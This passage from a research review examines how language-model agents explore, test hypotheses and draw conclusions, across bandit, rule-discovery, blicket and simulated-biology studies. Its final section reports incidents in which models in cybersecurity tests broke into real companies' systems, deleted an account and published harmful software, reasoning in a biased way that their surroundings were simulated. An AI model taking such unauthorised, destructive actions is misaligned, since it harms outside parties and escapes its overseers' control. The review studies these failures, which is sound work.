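Helpful labels matched the rewards. For misleading labels, the researchers swapped the names of the best and worst arms. They ran each combination ten times and measured *normalised regret*, which is 0 for a model that always picks the best arm and 1 for one that always picks the worst. A model that tries each arm once and then stays with the best gives up 75 of a possible 500 points, so its normalised regret is 0.15. UCB1, which ignores the labels, also scores 0.15. The table shows the results on the farm task.

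| Labels | OLMo | Qwen | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, helpful | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Ranks, misleading | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Types of land, helpful | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Types of land, misleading | 0.97 | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Praise and blame, helpful | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
| Praise and blame, misleading | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.15 |

Qwen's results are the clearest evidence that a prior can suppress exploration. It tried all three arms in every run when the prompt described a bandit problem and the labels were random, but when the labels correctly ranked the arms, it chose "Highest Reward" on every turn of every run. This earned the maximum reward, but when the label was false, Qwen lost most of the available reward by choosing the same way.

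By contrast, OLMo explored too little even without a strong prior. With random labels, it tried only 1.4 fields per run on average, although it had no reason to prefer any of them. Its average regret was 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected of an agent that picks one field at random and stays there. The labels mainly determined which field OLMo stayed in. On the clothing task with misleading ranks, it chose the worst item on every turn of all ten runs.

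Ten runs are few, but enough to support the largest differences. If every run with random labels ends with the model stuck on one field, the average of ten runs has a standard error of about 0.13. The gap between 0.47 and 0.91 is more than three times that error. The difference between Gemini's 0.15 and 0.17 is too small to distinguish from chance.

Among smaller versions of Qwen3 tested on the farm task, greater size helped more with random labels than with misleading ranks. With random labels, the version with 8 billion parameters tried 1.6 fields on average, while those with 14 and 32 billion tried all three. With misleading ranks, the two larger versions still had a regret of 0.71.

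Gemini did well on the farm task, but its regret was 0.56 on the clothing task with misleading descriptions. In one run, the shopper lived in a cold climate, but the best item was a tank top. Gemini had earned 25 from a flannel shirt and 50 from a medium-weight T-shirt. It wrote that the tank top had never been tried but was "a poor candidate for exploration" because of the cold. On the next turn it went back to the flannel shirt, reasoning that a warm shirt's true average might be higher than its results so far. Although Gemini discussed balancing exploration and exploitation, it used its prior to decide which item to try again.

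Adding arms also raised Gemini's regret in the openly described bandit problem with misleading ranks, from 0.27 with three arms to 0.60 with five. With five arms, it tried fewer than three on average. Comparisons between Gemini and the other two models need some care, because Gemini's reasoning had no length limit, while OLMo and Qwen were limited to 150 tokens, or roughly a hundred words.

### Is it a mistake to trust the label?

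Austin and colleagues treat any influence of the labels as a departure from proper reward-driven choice. A Bayesian would disagree, because names usually carry information. A farmer who knows nothing else about two fields should plant the one called "Productive Grassland" first. Whether she should ever try the other depends on how sure she is that the name is accurate.

Suppose a model has just earned 25 from the "Highest Reward" field and has nine turns left. The "Lowest Reward" field gives d less if the labels are true and d more if they are swapped. Trying it once loses d if the labels are true, but if they are swapped, the model can gain d on all nine turns. The trial is therefore worthwhile if the chance of a swap is above 1/10, which is the 1/(T + 1) threshold from the earlier two-arm problem.

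A model that never leaves the first field either gives the labels more than a 90% chance of being right or isn't planning ahead. Such confidence may be reasonable in ordinary use, where people seldom swap labels on purpose. But a designer who tests an agent only on tasks with accurate labels can't tell whether it succeeds by learning from rewards or by reading the labels.

### Negative rewards and warnings

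The researchers then changed the rewards to −25, −50 and −75. The gaps between the arms stayed the same, so the models could gain just as much by finding the best arm, but they explored much more. Qwen, which had never left the arm called "Highest Reward" in the openly described bandit problem, now tried all three arms in every run. OLMo's regret on the farm fell from 0.91 to 0.42 with misleading ranks, and from 0.47 to 0.14 with random labels.

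In a further test, the researchers forced the model to start with the arm that had the most attractive label, then varied the reward from −2 to 2. OLMo and Qwen were much more likely to switch arms after a negative reward. Gemini showed this effect only on the clothing task with descriptive labels. The size of the reward had no consistent effect.

Austin and colleagues suggest that models expect rewards on a particular scale because of the conventions in their training text. A greedy agent that assumes any untried arm pays zero would produce the same pattern. It would leave an arm that pays −25 and never leave one that pays 25, because its prior is optimistic when rewards are negative and pessimistic when they are positive. It gives no weight to information in either case, so the extra switching is weak evidence that the models did. People in Krueger and colleagues' experiment also chose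 unfamiliar slot machines more often when they were losing points, and a prior explained that result too.

Warnings in the prompt better indicate what was holding each model back. One version warned that the action names might be misleading. Another added "Make sure to explore". The table shows normalised regret on the farm task.

| Model and labels | Original prompt | With warning | With warning and instruction to explore |
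|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, random strings | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| OLMo, misleading ranks | 0.91 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| Qwen, misleading ranks | 0.71 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Qwen, helpful ranks | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.21 |

A warning about names should help a model that relies on them too much but do little when the names are random, and it had these effects on OLMo. With random labels, the instruction to explore lowered OLMo's regret to the level of UCB1. This suggests that OLMo could find the best field and stay there once it had tried all three, but tended not to try them all without the instruction.

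The warning did not always help, though. With misleading descriptions, it cut Gemini's regret on the clothing task from 0.56 to 0.18 but raised Qwen's on the farm task from 0.28 to 0.45. With helpful labels, both additions usually made results worse, because the models used turns to check accurate names.

### Routes learned in training

A prior can also come from narrow training on the task itself. Bae, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Align While Search*, studied agents that look for objects in simulated homes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on recordings of expert searches, then tested it in homes with similar layouts but the objects in different places. In 84.5% of searches, the agent visited the rooms in an order it had learned in training.

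Repeating a route is a mistake when something seen on the way makes another room more likely. If an object is equally likely to be in any of five rooms and the rooms are equally easy to reach, the search order doesn't matter. Bae and colleagues conclude that the agent was not adapting to what it observed. We can't tell from the routes alone whether it expected the objects to be in their old places or was just copying the experts' movements. Copying would resemble Laskin and colleagues' finding that a model trained only on experts' behaviour usually failed to explore.

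Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* that the range of training tasks also affects how much an agent explores. They trained one copy of a model on AppWorld, a set of everyday computer tasks such as managing email, and another on a broader range of command-line tasks. On AppWorld, the narrowly trained copy solved 44% of tasks on the first attempt, compared with 35% for the broadly trained copy. With ten attempts per task, the broadly trained copy did slightly better, solving 69% compared with 66%. Narrow training improved the agent's first approach but reduced the variety across its ten attempts.

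### Evidence in plain sight

The main experiment in the same paper tested whether agents would follow up an unexpected discovery. The researchers put a complete solution to each task where the agent was likely to come across it, usually as a file called "solution.sh" in its working directory. They counted how often the agent saw the file's name and how often it opened or ran the file.

On a set of command-line tasks, three models saw the solution in 79–81% of runs but used or opened it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, the solution was a command whose help page had the description "returns the complete solution to this task". The model gpt-oss-120b saw this description in 97.5% of runs and called the command in 0.5%.

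Opening an unknown file takes only one command. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b succeeded 44.5% of the time without a planted solution. If the file had only a 5% chance of containing a working answer, opening it would raise the agent's chance of success by almost three percentage points. A pessimistic prior could justify leaving the file closed only if the agent thought the chance of finding a working answer there was close to zero.

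The agents do not seem to have avoided the solution because they thought it was a trap or cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another model to check the agents' reasoning after each discovery and found that it generally did not mention the solution. More reasoning also made agents more likely to use the solution. When gpt-oss-120b saw the solution on the command-line tasks, it opened or used it in 18% of runs with low reasoning effort and 46% with high effort. Agents used the solution much more often when the researchers put it directly into the instructions.

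These agents had the evidence in their context and could understand it, so a lack of exploration is only part of the problem. They looked for the information their plan required and paid little attention to anything else. On a set of software bugs, giving agents a dedicated file editor made them less likely to follow up a solution they had seen, even though it raised the share of bugs they fixed.

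### Games with unfamiliar rules

In the studies above, the agents could often do well by relying on familiar procedures. *OdysseyArena* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead has four environments where the agent has to discover the rules. One is a puzzle in which switching one light may change others according to a hidden logical rule. Gemini 3 Pro Preview turned on all the lights in 44% of attempts, compared with 82% for people. When the researchers told the strongest models the rules, the models succeeded almost every time.

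Xu and colleagues examined 47 of Gemini's failed runs by hand and gave each one or more labels. They found limited exploration in 38, meaning the agent settled on a poor strategy without systematically testing alternatives. They found memory failures in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in only 2. At least 18 runs must have had both limited exploration and memory failures, so we can't conclude from these counts that limited exploration alone caused the 38 failures.

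The most recent evidence comes from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of twenty text games whose hidden rules are new or contradict common sense. In one, a player gets promoted by stealing a colleague's lunch but not by working hard. The agent plays each game five or ten times and can use what it learned in earlier rounds. The table shows scores as a percentage of a reference score, usually the best possible.

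| Player | Best round | Average round | Gain from early to late rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.1 | 61.0 | +23.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.2 | 56.1 | +23.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 34.0 | 22.3 | +9.2 |
| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | +10.4 |
| Best person in each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | +21.6 |

Strong models can overcome expectations that a game contradicts. Ten of the eleven models had a higher best score than the average person. This is a large change from the models of 2024, which mostly failed to explore five buttons.

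The agents' remaining failures often began with a premature conclusion. In one run of a gem-combining game, Claude Opus 5 tried a combination that failed, recorded the rule "never combine tier-3 gems", and then repeated a plan that earned 426 of a possible 791 points. In another run, a separate program rewrote the agent's instructions between rounds. After the agent tried a single combination of advanced gems and it failed, the program forbade all such combinations.

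One failure is weak evidence for a "never" rule. Under a uniform prior, it lowers the expected success rate only from 1/2 to 1/3, but the rule treats the rate as zero. An agent that follows the rule stops testing and so gets no evidence that could correct the rule, as in Denrell and March's hot stove effect.

Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more widely than agents. In games that stayed the same from round to round, the similarity between one round's actions and the next round's was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents using Claude Opus 5. After a round where their score fell, people set a personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. But the people in this comparison were the three highest scorers in each game, and choosing players by their best score favours those who recovered from setbacks. The 33% is also based on only 39 cases.

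Another recent benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, puts agents in unfamiliar visual environments. It could test exploration in strong models too, but Li and colleagues point out that its scores also depend on how well a model interprets images.

### Which comparisons isolate the prior?

A strong prior is one of several possible reasons an agent explores little. To isolate the effect of the prior, an experiment must change what the agent expects while leaving the rewards, the available evidence and the agent's memory unchanged.

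| Comparison | What changes | Does it isolate the prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Austin and colleagues: random or misleading names | Expectations about each arm | Yes |
| Bae and colleagues: familiar routes in changed homes | Where the objects are | No: the agent may be copying a habit |
| Engländer and colleagues: solution seen or used | Nothing: the two counts come from the same runs | No: it separates finding evidence from using it |
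| Xu and colleagues: rules hidden or stated | The need to explore, infer and remember | No |
| Li and colleagues: one model in different software | Memory, tools and instructions | No: it tests the effect of the software |

*Learn2Play Bench* comes close to isolating the effect of a model's prior beliefs, since many of its rules contradict what a model would expect. But it has no matching version of each game with sensible rules. If two versions differed only in whether hard work or stealing lunches led to promotion, the difference in learning would measure the effect of the prior. The clean comparison so far covers only three fairly weak models in a very simple task, and the evidence on strong models comes from tests that don't separate the prior from other causes.

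**Weak statistical inference** is the simplest rival explanation. An agent may try every arm and still misjudge the results. If two arms pay off 60% and 40% of the time, then after ten pulls of each, the worse arm will have paid off at least as often as the better one in about one case in four, compared with about one in 400 if the rates are 80% and 20%. Sasso and colleagues found that GPT-4 did about as well as the standard algorithms when two arms differed by at least 40 percentage points but struggled when they differed by 20. In *Semantic Bandits* the main rewards had no noise, so one pull of each arm was enough to identify the best, and difficult statistics cannot explain the failures there. Games with hidden rules also require an agent to choose informative tests of a hypothesis it has stated, which is a separate skill.

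Poor memory can look like reluctance to explore, because an agent that forgets where it has been will keep going back. When Sasso and colleagues had models search a grid of 25 squares for a hidden reward, the models often revisited squares. Telling them to consult their record of visited squares helped but did not solve the problem. In *OdysseyArena*, the agent's context kept its past actions and results but left out its earlier reasoning, so an agent halfway through a planned series of tests had to work out again why it had started them.

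*Learn2Play Bench* gives the strongest evidence that memory matters. With no record of earlier rounds, Claude Opus 5 got slightly worse over a game, by 5 points on average. With a complete record, it gained 11. It gained 21 in OpenCode, a program that let it review notes and run calculations between moves, and 27 in Claude Code, a similar program from the model's developer. The model's weights, and any prior they contain, were the same in every setup.

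Training that rewards quick completion could also make agents explore less. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, had agents do tasks in text-based houses and then quizzed them about the houses. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 63% of questions about where things were, but only 36% of questions about hidden properties, such as whether a box was locked. An agent can often learn where an object is by entering a room, but it has to try opening a box to find out that it is locked.

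Liu and colleagues attribute this to training that rewards finishing a task in as few actions as possible, but they did not compare agents with different training to test this explanation. A quiz question counted as unanswerable if the agent had never collected the evidence needed to answer it, so some of the low scores may come from agents that guessed instead of admitting they didn't know.

If the explanation is right, the agent's behavior depends more on its horizon than on its prior. An agent with one task to finish gains nothing from trying a box that the task does not involve, however uncertain it is about the lock. Similarly, Lange and Sprekeler's networks learned not to explore when their lifetimes in training were too short to benefit from it. An experiment could test whether a longer horizon makes language models try more boxes by telling some agents that they will have more tasks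 in the same house and others that they won't.

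## Which tests do language models choose when they investigate a hypothesis?

The agents in the previous section earned points for acting well, so testing an option could lose them points. When an agent only has to find out how something works, a test uses up little more than a turn. The agent should therefore choose the test that best separates the explanations it still considers possible. Psychologists have studied for decades how people make this choice, and researchers now give language models the tasks from those studies.

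Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The students tried to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted it. His rule was "three numbers in increasing order", but the most common first guess was "numbers increasing by two". The table shows the answers a student would get to four proposals under that guess and under three other rules that fit 2, 4, 6.

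| Possible rule | 8, 10, 12 | 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4, 7 | 6, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing by two (the guess) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Any increasing numbers | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Three even numbers | yes | no | no | yes |
| Consecutive even numbers, increasing | yes | no | no | no |

Suppose the student proposes 8, 10, 12, which is *compatible* with her guess, and the answer is "yes". All four rules predicted that answer, so by Bayes' rule her probabilities don't change. If she instead proposes 2, 4, 7, the test is *incompatible* with her guess, which predicts "no". The answer is "yes", and only one rule in the table allows it, so she can identify the correct rule.

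Only six students announced the correct rule on their first attempt. Their average ratio of incompatible to compatible tests was 1.79, compared with 0.24 for the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. More than half the time, students who had just heard that their rule was wrong still proposed another set that fitted it. Psychologists call the tendency to look for evidence that supports one's belief *confirmation bias*.

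### When a compatible test is the better one

Klayman and Ha (1987) objected in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* that testing examples that fit your guess is different from protecting the guess from disproof. Suppose you guess "increasing by two" when the true rule is the narrower "consecutive even numbers". Any set that breaks your guess also breaks the true rule, so testing such sets always gets the "no" you expect. Only a set that fits your guess, such as 1, 3, 5, can expose the mistake. Wason had deliberately chosen a rule so broad that any set fitting one of the usual guesses would also fit the rule.

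The better test therefore depends on the tester's prior. Suppose she gives her guess a 50% chance of being right, "any increasing numbers" 40%, and the other two rules 5% each. By her estimate, 2, 4, 7 has a 40% chance of disproving her guess, and 1, 3, 5 has a 10% chance. If she instead gives 40% to "consecutive even numbers" and 5% to "any increasing numbers", the chances become 5% and 45%.

Klayman and Ha argue that compatible tests are often the better choice, because people usually investigate things that are rare. Suppose 1% of people have a disease, and a doctor's rule also picks out 1% of people, half of them wrongly. The rule misses half the people who have the disease. The doctor has a 50% chance of finding an error if she examines someone the rule picks out, but only about a 0.5% chance if she examines someone it doesn't.

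### Language models and hidden number rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's task with many different rules. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without *thinking mode*, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. This made eleven test conditions. Each of the 80 games began with three numbers that fitted four rules, including the hidden one. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule.

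In every condition, the models ran more tests that were compatible with their guess than tests that were incompatible with it. An incompatible test contradicts the guess if it fits the hidden rule. The ratio of incompatible to compatible tests ranged from 0.14 to 0.72, so between about one in eight and two in five tests were incompatible. Higher ratios tended to accompany higher success rates, which ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a ratio of 0.66.

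The three models that ran in both modes complicate this picture.

| Model | Success: standard | Success: thinking | Ratio: standard | Ratio: thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 21% | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-14B | 23% | 34% | 0.72 | 0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 33% | 41% | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Thinking mode raised success in all three models but lowered the ratio, so they must have improved in some other way, perhaps by guessing better or learning more from each answer. A correlation between the ratio and success therefore can't establish that incompatible tests caused the success.

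The ratio is also weak evidence about a model's prior. A model may keep proposing examples of its guess because it is almost certain of the guess, because it expects the true rule to be narrower, or just out of habit. Jhaveri and colleagues acknowledge Klayman and Ha's objection and point out that the hidden rules in their own task were generally broad. Compatible tests were therefore a poor choice in that task, but a model that expected narrow rules would have had a good reason to choose them.

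### AND and OR machines

A second task makes the possible hypotheses easier to count. In the *blicket test*, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000, some of the objects in front of a machine are "blickets". The machine lights up either when any blicket is on it (an OR rule) or only when all the blickets are on it (an AND rule). The learner must work out which objects are blickets and which rule applies.

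Four objects can form 16 sets of blickets, counting the empty set. With two possible rules for each set, there are 32 hypotheses at the start. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measure what a test achieves by its *information gain*,

log₂(hypotheses left before the test / hypotheses left after it).

Information gain is measured in bits, and a learner who narrows 32 equally likely hypotheses to one gains 5 bits. Before running a test, a learner can calculate its expected gain by averaging the gains from the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. The table shows the expected gain for the first test, when all 32 hypotheses are equally likely. An AND machine with no blickets counts as always on, because no blicket is ever missing.

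| Objects on the machine | Hypotheses that predict "on" | Gain if on | Gain if off | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.68 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 22 | 0.54 | 1.68 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 31 | 0.05 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

The best first test uses two objects, since it rules out half the hypotheses whatever the result. But a learner whose prior strongly favors the OR rule should start with one object. If the learner gives that rule a 90% chance, the expected information gain from testing one object rises to almost 1 bit, and the gain from testing two falls to 0.88 bits.

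Suppose two of the four objects are blickets and the learner tests each object alone. If the machine follows an OR rule, these four tests rule out every hypothesis except the correct one. If it follows an AND rule, the machine stays off every time and 12 hypotheses remain. A learner who chooses tests to suit the rule it expects can therefore learn much less when the machine follows a different one.

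### Is there a prior in favour of OR?

In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) let language models experiment with four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. The models could move one object at a time, for up to 32 steps, and then had to identify the blickets. They generally did worse with AND machines than with OR machines, across models and prompts. A program that always chose the test with the highest expected information gain solved every case and needed about as many steps for either rule, so AND machines are not inherently harder for a learner who tests well. Some models, including Gemma 3 and DeepSeek's reasoning model, at times eliminated hypotheses more slowly than a program that moved objects at random.

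A moderate prior in favour of OR would not explain such failures. A Bayesian learner with the 90% prior would be surprised when all four single objects failed, and would soon try all four together. When the machine lit up, she could remove one object at a time to see which ones it needed. Starting from an empty machine, this procedure takes 17 moves. A model that still fails after 32 steps must have a much stronger prior, follow up poorly on surprising results, or misread them.

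To separate these causes, GX-Chen and colleagues gave every model the same records of earlier tests. All the models did better on AND machines when the tests in the record were chosen by the program that picks the best tests than when they were chosen by GPT-4o, so poor tests were part of the problem. Even with the program's record, most models still made mistakes, and GPT-4o still did worse on AND machines than on OR machines. These remaining errors are failures of inference, because the program's record left only one possible hypothesis, and any prior that gave the truth some probability should have led to the right answer.

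Ambiguous evidence reveals a learner's prior more clearly, because the learner has to rely on its own expectations to interpret it. In another experiment, models first saw evidence about which kind of rule a machine followed, then saw ambiguous results for new objects on the same machine. Most models favoured an OR rule even when the earlier evidence pointed to an AND rule. Human adults had shown the same preference in earlier research, whereas four-year-olds had accepted the AND rule. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the preference from text written by adults, but they did not test this.

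Expectations about the possible rules can also affect how much a learner explores. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), 85 children aged four and five experimented with three objects. Children who had first seen demonstrations that a machine could follow either an AND or an OR rule tried about 5.4 different combinations on average, while those who had seen only ambiguous demonstrations tried about 3.8.

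Samiei and colleagues more recently found that a strong model can largely overcome the preference for OR, at least with four objects. Adults and models chose their own tests, and the table shows how often they identified both the blickets and the rule.

| Learner | AND machines | OR machines |
|---|---|---|
| People | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
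| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

GPT-5 did better than the average person with both rules. In the AND cases that each solved, GPT-5 averaged 10.4 tests and people averaged 11.2. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally did worse on AND machines than the best people, but they selected those people for having made no mistakes. The comparison with the average person is fairer, although GPT-5's 24 trials covered only six arrangements of blickets, each repeated four times.

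### Changing which tests a model chooses

Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts based on methods that had helped people with Wason's task. *Think-in-Opposites* tells the model to take one property of its last proposal and write a new set of numbers with the opposite property. *Dual-Goal* asks it to find two rules, one for sets called "DAX" and one for all other sets, called "MED". Klayman and Ha describe an earlier study in which people given the DAX and MED labels ran even fewer incompatible tests than usual but solved the task more often. They treated the two rules as separate guesses and tried examples of each.

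In thinking mode, the Think-in-Opposites and Dual-Goal prompts raised the models' average success from 42% to 56%. Without thinking mode, average success was 19%, which Think-in-Opposites raised to 25% and Dual-Goal lowered to 13%.

Longer reasoning cannot explain all of the improvement. With the Dual-Goal prompt, Qwen3-14B in thinking mode wrote about as much per turn as before, yet its success rate rose from 34% to 58% and its ratio of incompatible to compatible tests doubled. But a prompt can also help when the ratio barely changes, as when Think-in-Opposites raised the success rate of another model, QwQ-32B, from 50% to 59%.

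The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen3 models on the tests the models had chosen when given the Think-in-Opposites prompt. Without the prompt, the fine-tuned models found number rules about as often as the original models did with it. They also improved on the blicket test, but less than the original models did when given a version of the prompt written for that task.

The training also helped outside rule discovery. When models could retry mathematics problems after being told their answer was wrong, the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B solved 60% of the problems from a 2025 competition, compared with 33% for the original. The larger Qwen3-32B improved only slightly, and that gain could be due to chance. Solving these problems involved no experiments, so the smaller model may have become more willing to abandon its first answer in general.

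Neither prompt tells a model which rules are likely, so the improvements are mainly evidence about search habits, which seem fairly easy to change. GX-Chen and colleagues also tried to change the prior. They had a model list possible hypotheses, then removed duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. The model then chose tests to eliminate as many hypotheses as possible. With enough hypotheses, it did as well on AND machines as on OR machines, even with eight objects.

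The models performed better as the starting list grew, although the instruction to eliminate hypotheses stayed the same. This is good evidence that they had not been considering AND rules enough. However, a longer list also gives the model a fuller written record to work from, so some of the improvement may come from better memory.

A list of possible rules doesn't help an agent if the true rule is missing from it. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) changed the machine's rule partway through a blicket test. They added a monitor that checked for signs of a rule change and prompted the agent to investigate. The monitor helped keep agents from committing to the old rule, but its designers had anticipated this kind of change. Monitors gave no reliable benefit when the order of the objects mattered or when the machine worked only some of the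 time.

A more direct approach is to have the model estimate information gain itself. *Learning to Explore Through Information-Directed Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design*, a Stanford course project by Zheng, tested this with Gemini 3.1 Flash on programming and legal prediction tasks. The agent outperformed one that simply reasoned about its next action, and it improved further when it also considered what an action would teach it about how to investigate.

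### Good experiments and wrong conclusions

A model can also run the right experiment and draw the wrong conclusion. In *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026) separated this failure from poor choice of experiments by using simulated organisms they understood completely. Each had 20 genes, three external signals and a hidden fault, such as a gene stuck at high activity. An agent could raise, lower or block genes and observe the effects. It had to name the fault before trying to restore the organism to health.

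Agents were better at repairing organisms than at explaining what was wrong with them. Claude Opus 4.6 repaired all 20 organisms of medium difficulty but scored 55% on diagnosis. A change to one gene can compensate for a fault in another, so a repair can work even if the diagnosis is wrong.

Running more experiments did not make the diagnoses more accurate. When the seven models ran more experiments than was typical for each of them, their diagnoses were correct 26% of the time, compared with 29% in their other sessions. In most organisms, the available experiments were enough to identify the fault.

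The researchers then looked at 43 organisms in which a fault other than the true one could initially explain the symptoms, but some experiment could rule it out. An experiment is *discriminating* if its result depends on which of the two faults is present. Of the agents' experiments, 24.1% were discriminating, compared with 19.2% of randomly chosen ones. The agents ran at least one discriminating experiment in 91% of sessions, usually long before they had to give a diagnosis, but only 30% of their diagnoses in those sessions were correct. One agent tested a suspected gene in three ways, and every result favoured the true fault. It ran 14 more experiments and still gave the suspected gene as its diagnosis.

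To find out where the reasoning failed, Gogleva and colleagues gave all seven models the same experiment records and gradually removed the help that came with them.

| What the model received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full record, two possible faults and what each predicts for every experiment | 88–100% |
| Full record and the two possible faults | 51–74% |
| Full record only | 37–77% |

The models could find the decisive result and interpret it when they knew what results each fault would produce. They had much more trouble predicting those results themselves. That difficulty may also explain which experiments they chose, since an agent can't recognise in advance that an experiment will distinguish between hypotheses unless it can predict a different result under each one.

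A strong prior about particular genes probably did not cause these errors. The genes had invented names, and using real human gene names made no difference in a separate test with 320 sessions. The models also readily rejected the hypothesis they had been given when a single result clearly contradicted it. If anything, they drew conclusions too readily. When a result fitted two faults equally well, allowing for measurement noise, most models picked one fault more often than they recognised that the result was inconclusive.

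Choosing poor experiments still lowered accuracy. The models correctly diagnosed between 9% and 58% of the 43 organisms when they investigated them themselves, and between 37% and 77% when they read the shared records, nearly all of which came from Opus 4.6. A better investigator's experiments helped the weaker models substantially, even though these models often failed to work out what the results implied.

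## Does believing that nothing is real make AI agents take dangerous actions?

The agents in Gogleva and colleagues' study diagnosed simulated organisms, so they could test whatever they liked without making a real organism suffer. An agent that wrongly believes its surroundings are simulated has the same reason to experiment freely, but its experiments can do real harm.

Suppose an agent gives probability s to being in a simulation and cares only about harm in the real world. An experiment would bring it a gain of G and, if its surroundings are real, would cause harm H. Its expected net gain is

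G − (1 − s)·H,

which is positive only if s is above 1 − G/H. If the harm would be 20 times the gain, the agent has to be more than 95% sure that nothing is real. If the harm would be 1,000 times the gain, it has to be more than 99.9% sure.

An agent that wrongly believes one action is safe is still careful about other actions, but an agent that is certain nothing is real has no reason to be careful about anything. It may also not learn from its mistakes, because the strangers it harms usually have no way to tell it.

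### Four incidents

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which the company's Claude models gained access to strangers' computer systems during tests. Anthropic found a fourth case in August and published a longer reassessment, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, in September.

In each test, a model had to break into a fictional organisation's computers and find a hidden piece of information. Its instructions said it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. The safeguards that normally block such work were off, as is standard in these tests.

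| Model | What it wrote about its surroundings | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The target was a real company, but part of the exercise | It lost access to the company's system |
| Mythos 5 | The internet it had reached was simulated | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | The internet was a complete replica | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | The machines belonged to the exercise | It used up its token budget |

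Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs and deleted a user account in one of them. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. The other two models each broke into a third party's system.

An agent can take dangerous actions without believing that nothing is real. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real, and the early Opus 4.6 never described its environment as simulated, but both assumed that they had permission.

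### From a false belief to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the models' false belief that real systems were part of the exercise. The models believed this because their instructions had ruled out internet access. The company judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It noted that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own, which might mean more advanced models respond better.

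By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In the September reassessment, Anthropic calls the first *biased reasoning*, meaning interpreting evidence selectively to justify one's actions, and the second *recklessness*. Anthropic also concedes there that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said.

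The research model's decision to stop was also less reassuring than it first seemed. When researchers restarted the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays.

This model had at least tested its surroundings. After its assigned target was shut down during the exercise, it spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was looking at a replica. Tests can expose a crude simulation, but a perfect replica would give the same results as the real internet, so no result can shift the odds between the two. Similarly, an agent that obeys a dogmatic prior never gets evidence against the punishment the prior predicts. The main reason to reject the replica hypothesis is that it was unlikely to begin with, because copying the whole internet for one exercise would be far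 too expensive.

Mythos 5 ran no systematic tests. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly treated new evidence as a sign of reality in about 1% of cases.

Some of that gap is reasonable, because the copies had not read that the exercise had no internet access. A Bayesian with a strong prior can see one realistic web page and still think the page is probably simulated. But the evidence should add up. Suppose an agent starts 99.9% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees seven independent signs, each three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Its confidence should fall to 31%.

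Mythos 5's answers moved the other way. Researchers paused the record at different points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of answers. The figure then fell to about 15%, and later to almost zero. This resembles the trapped priors described earlier, where a belief survives contrary evidence because the learner misreads that evidence. For example, Mythos 5 took the date, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged, although the year really was 2026.

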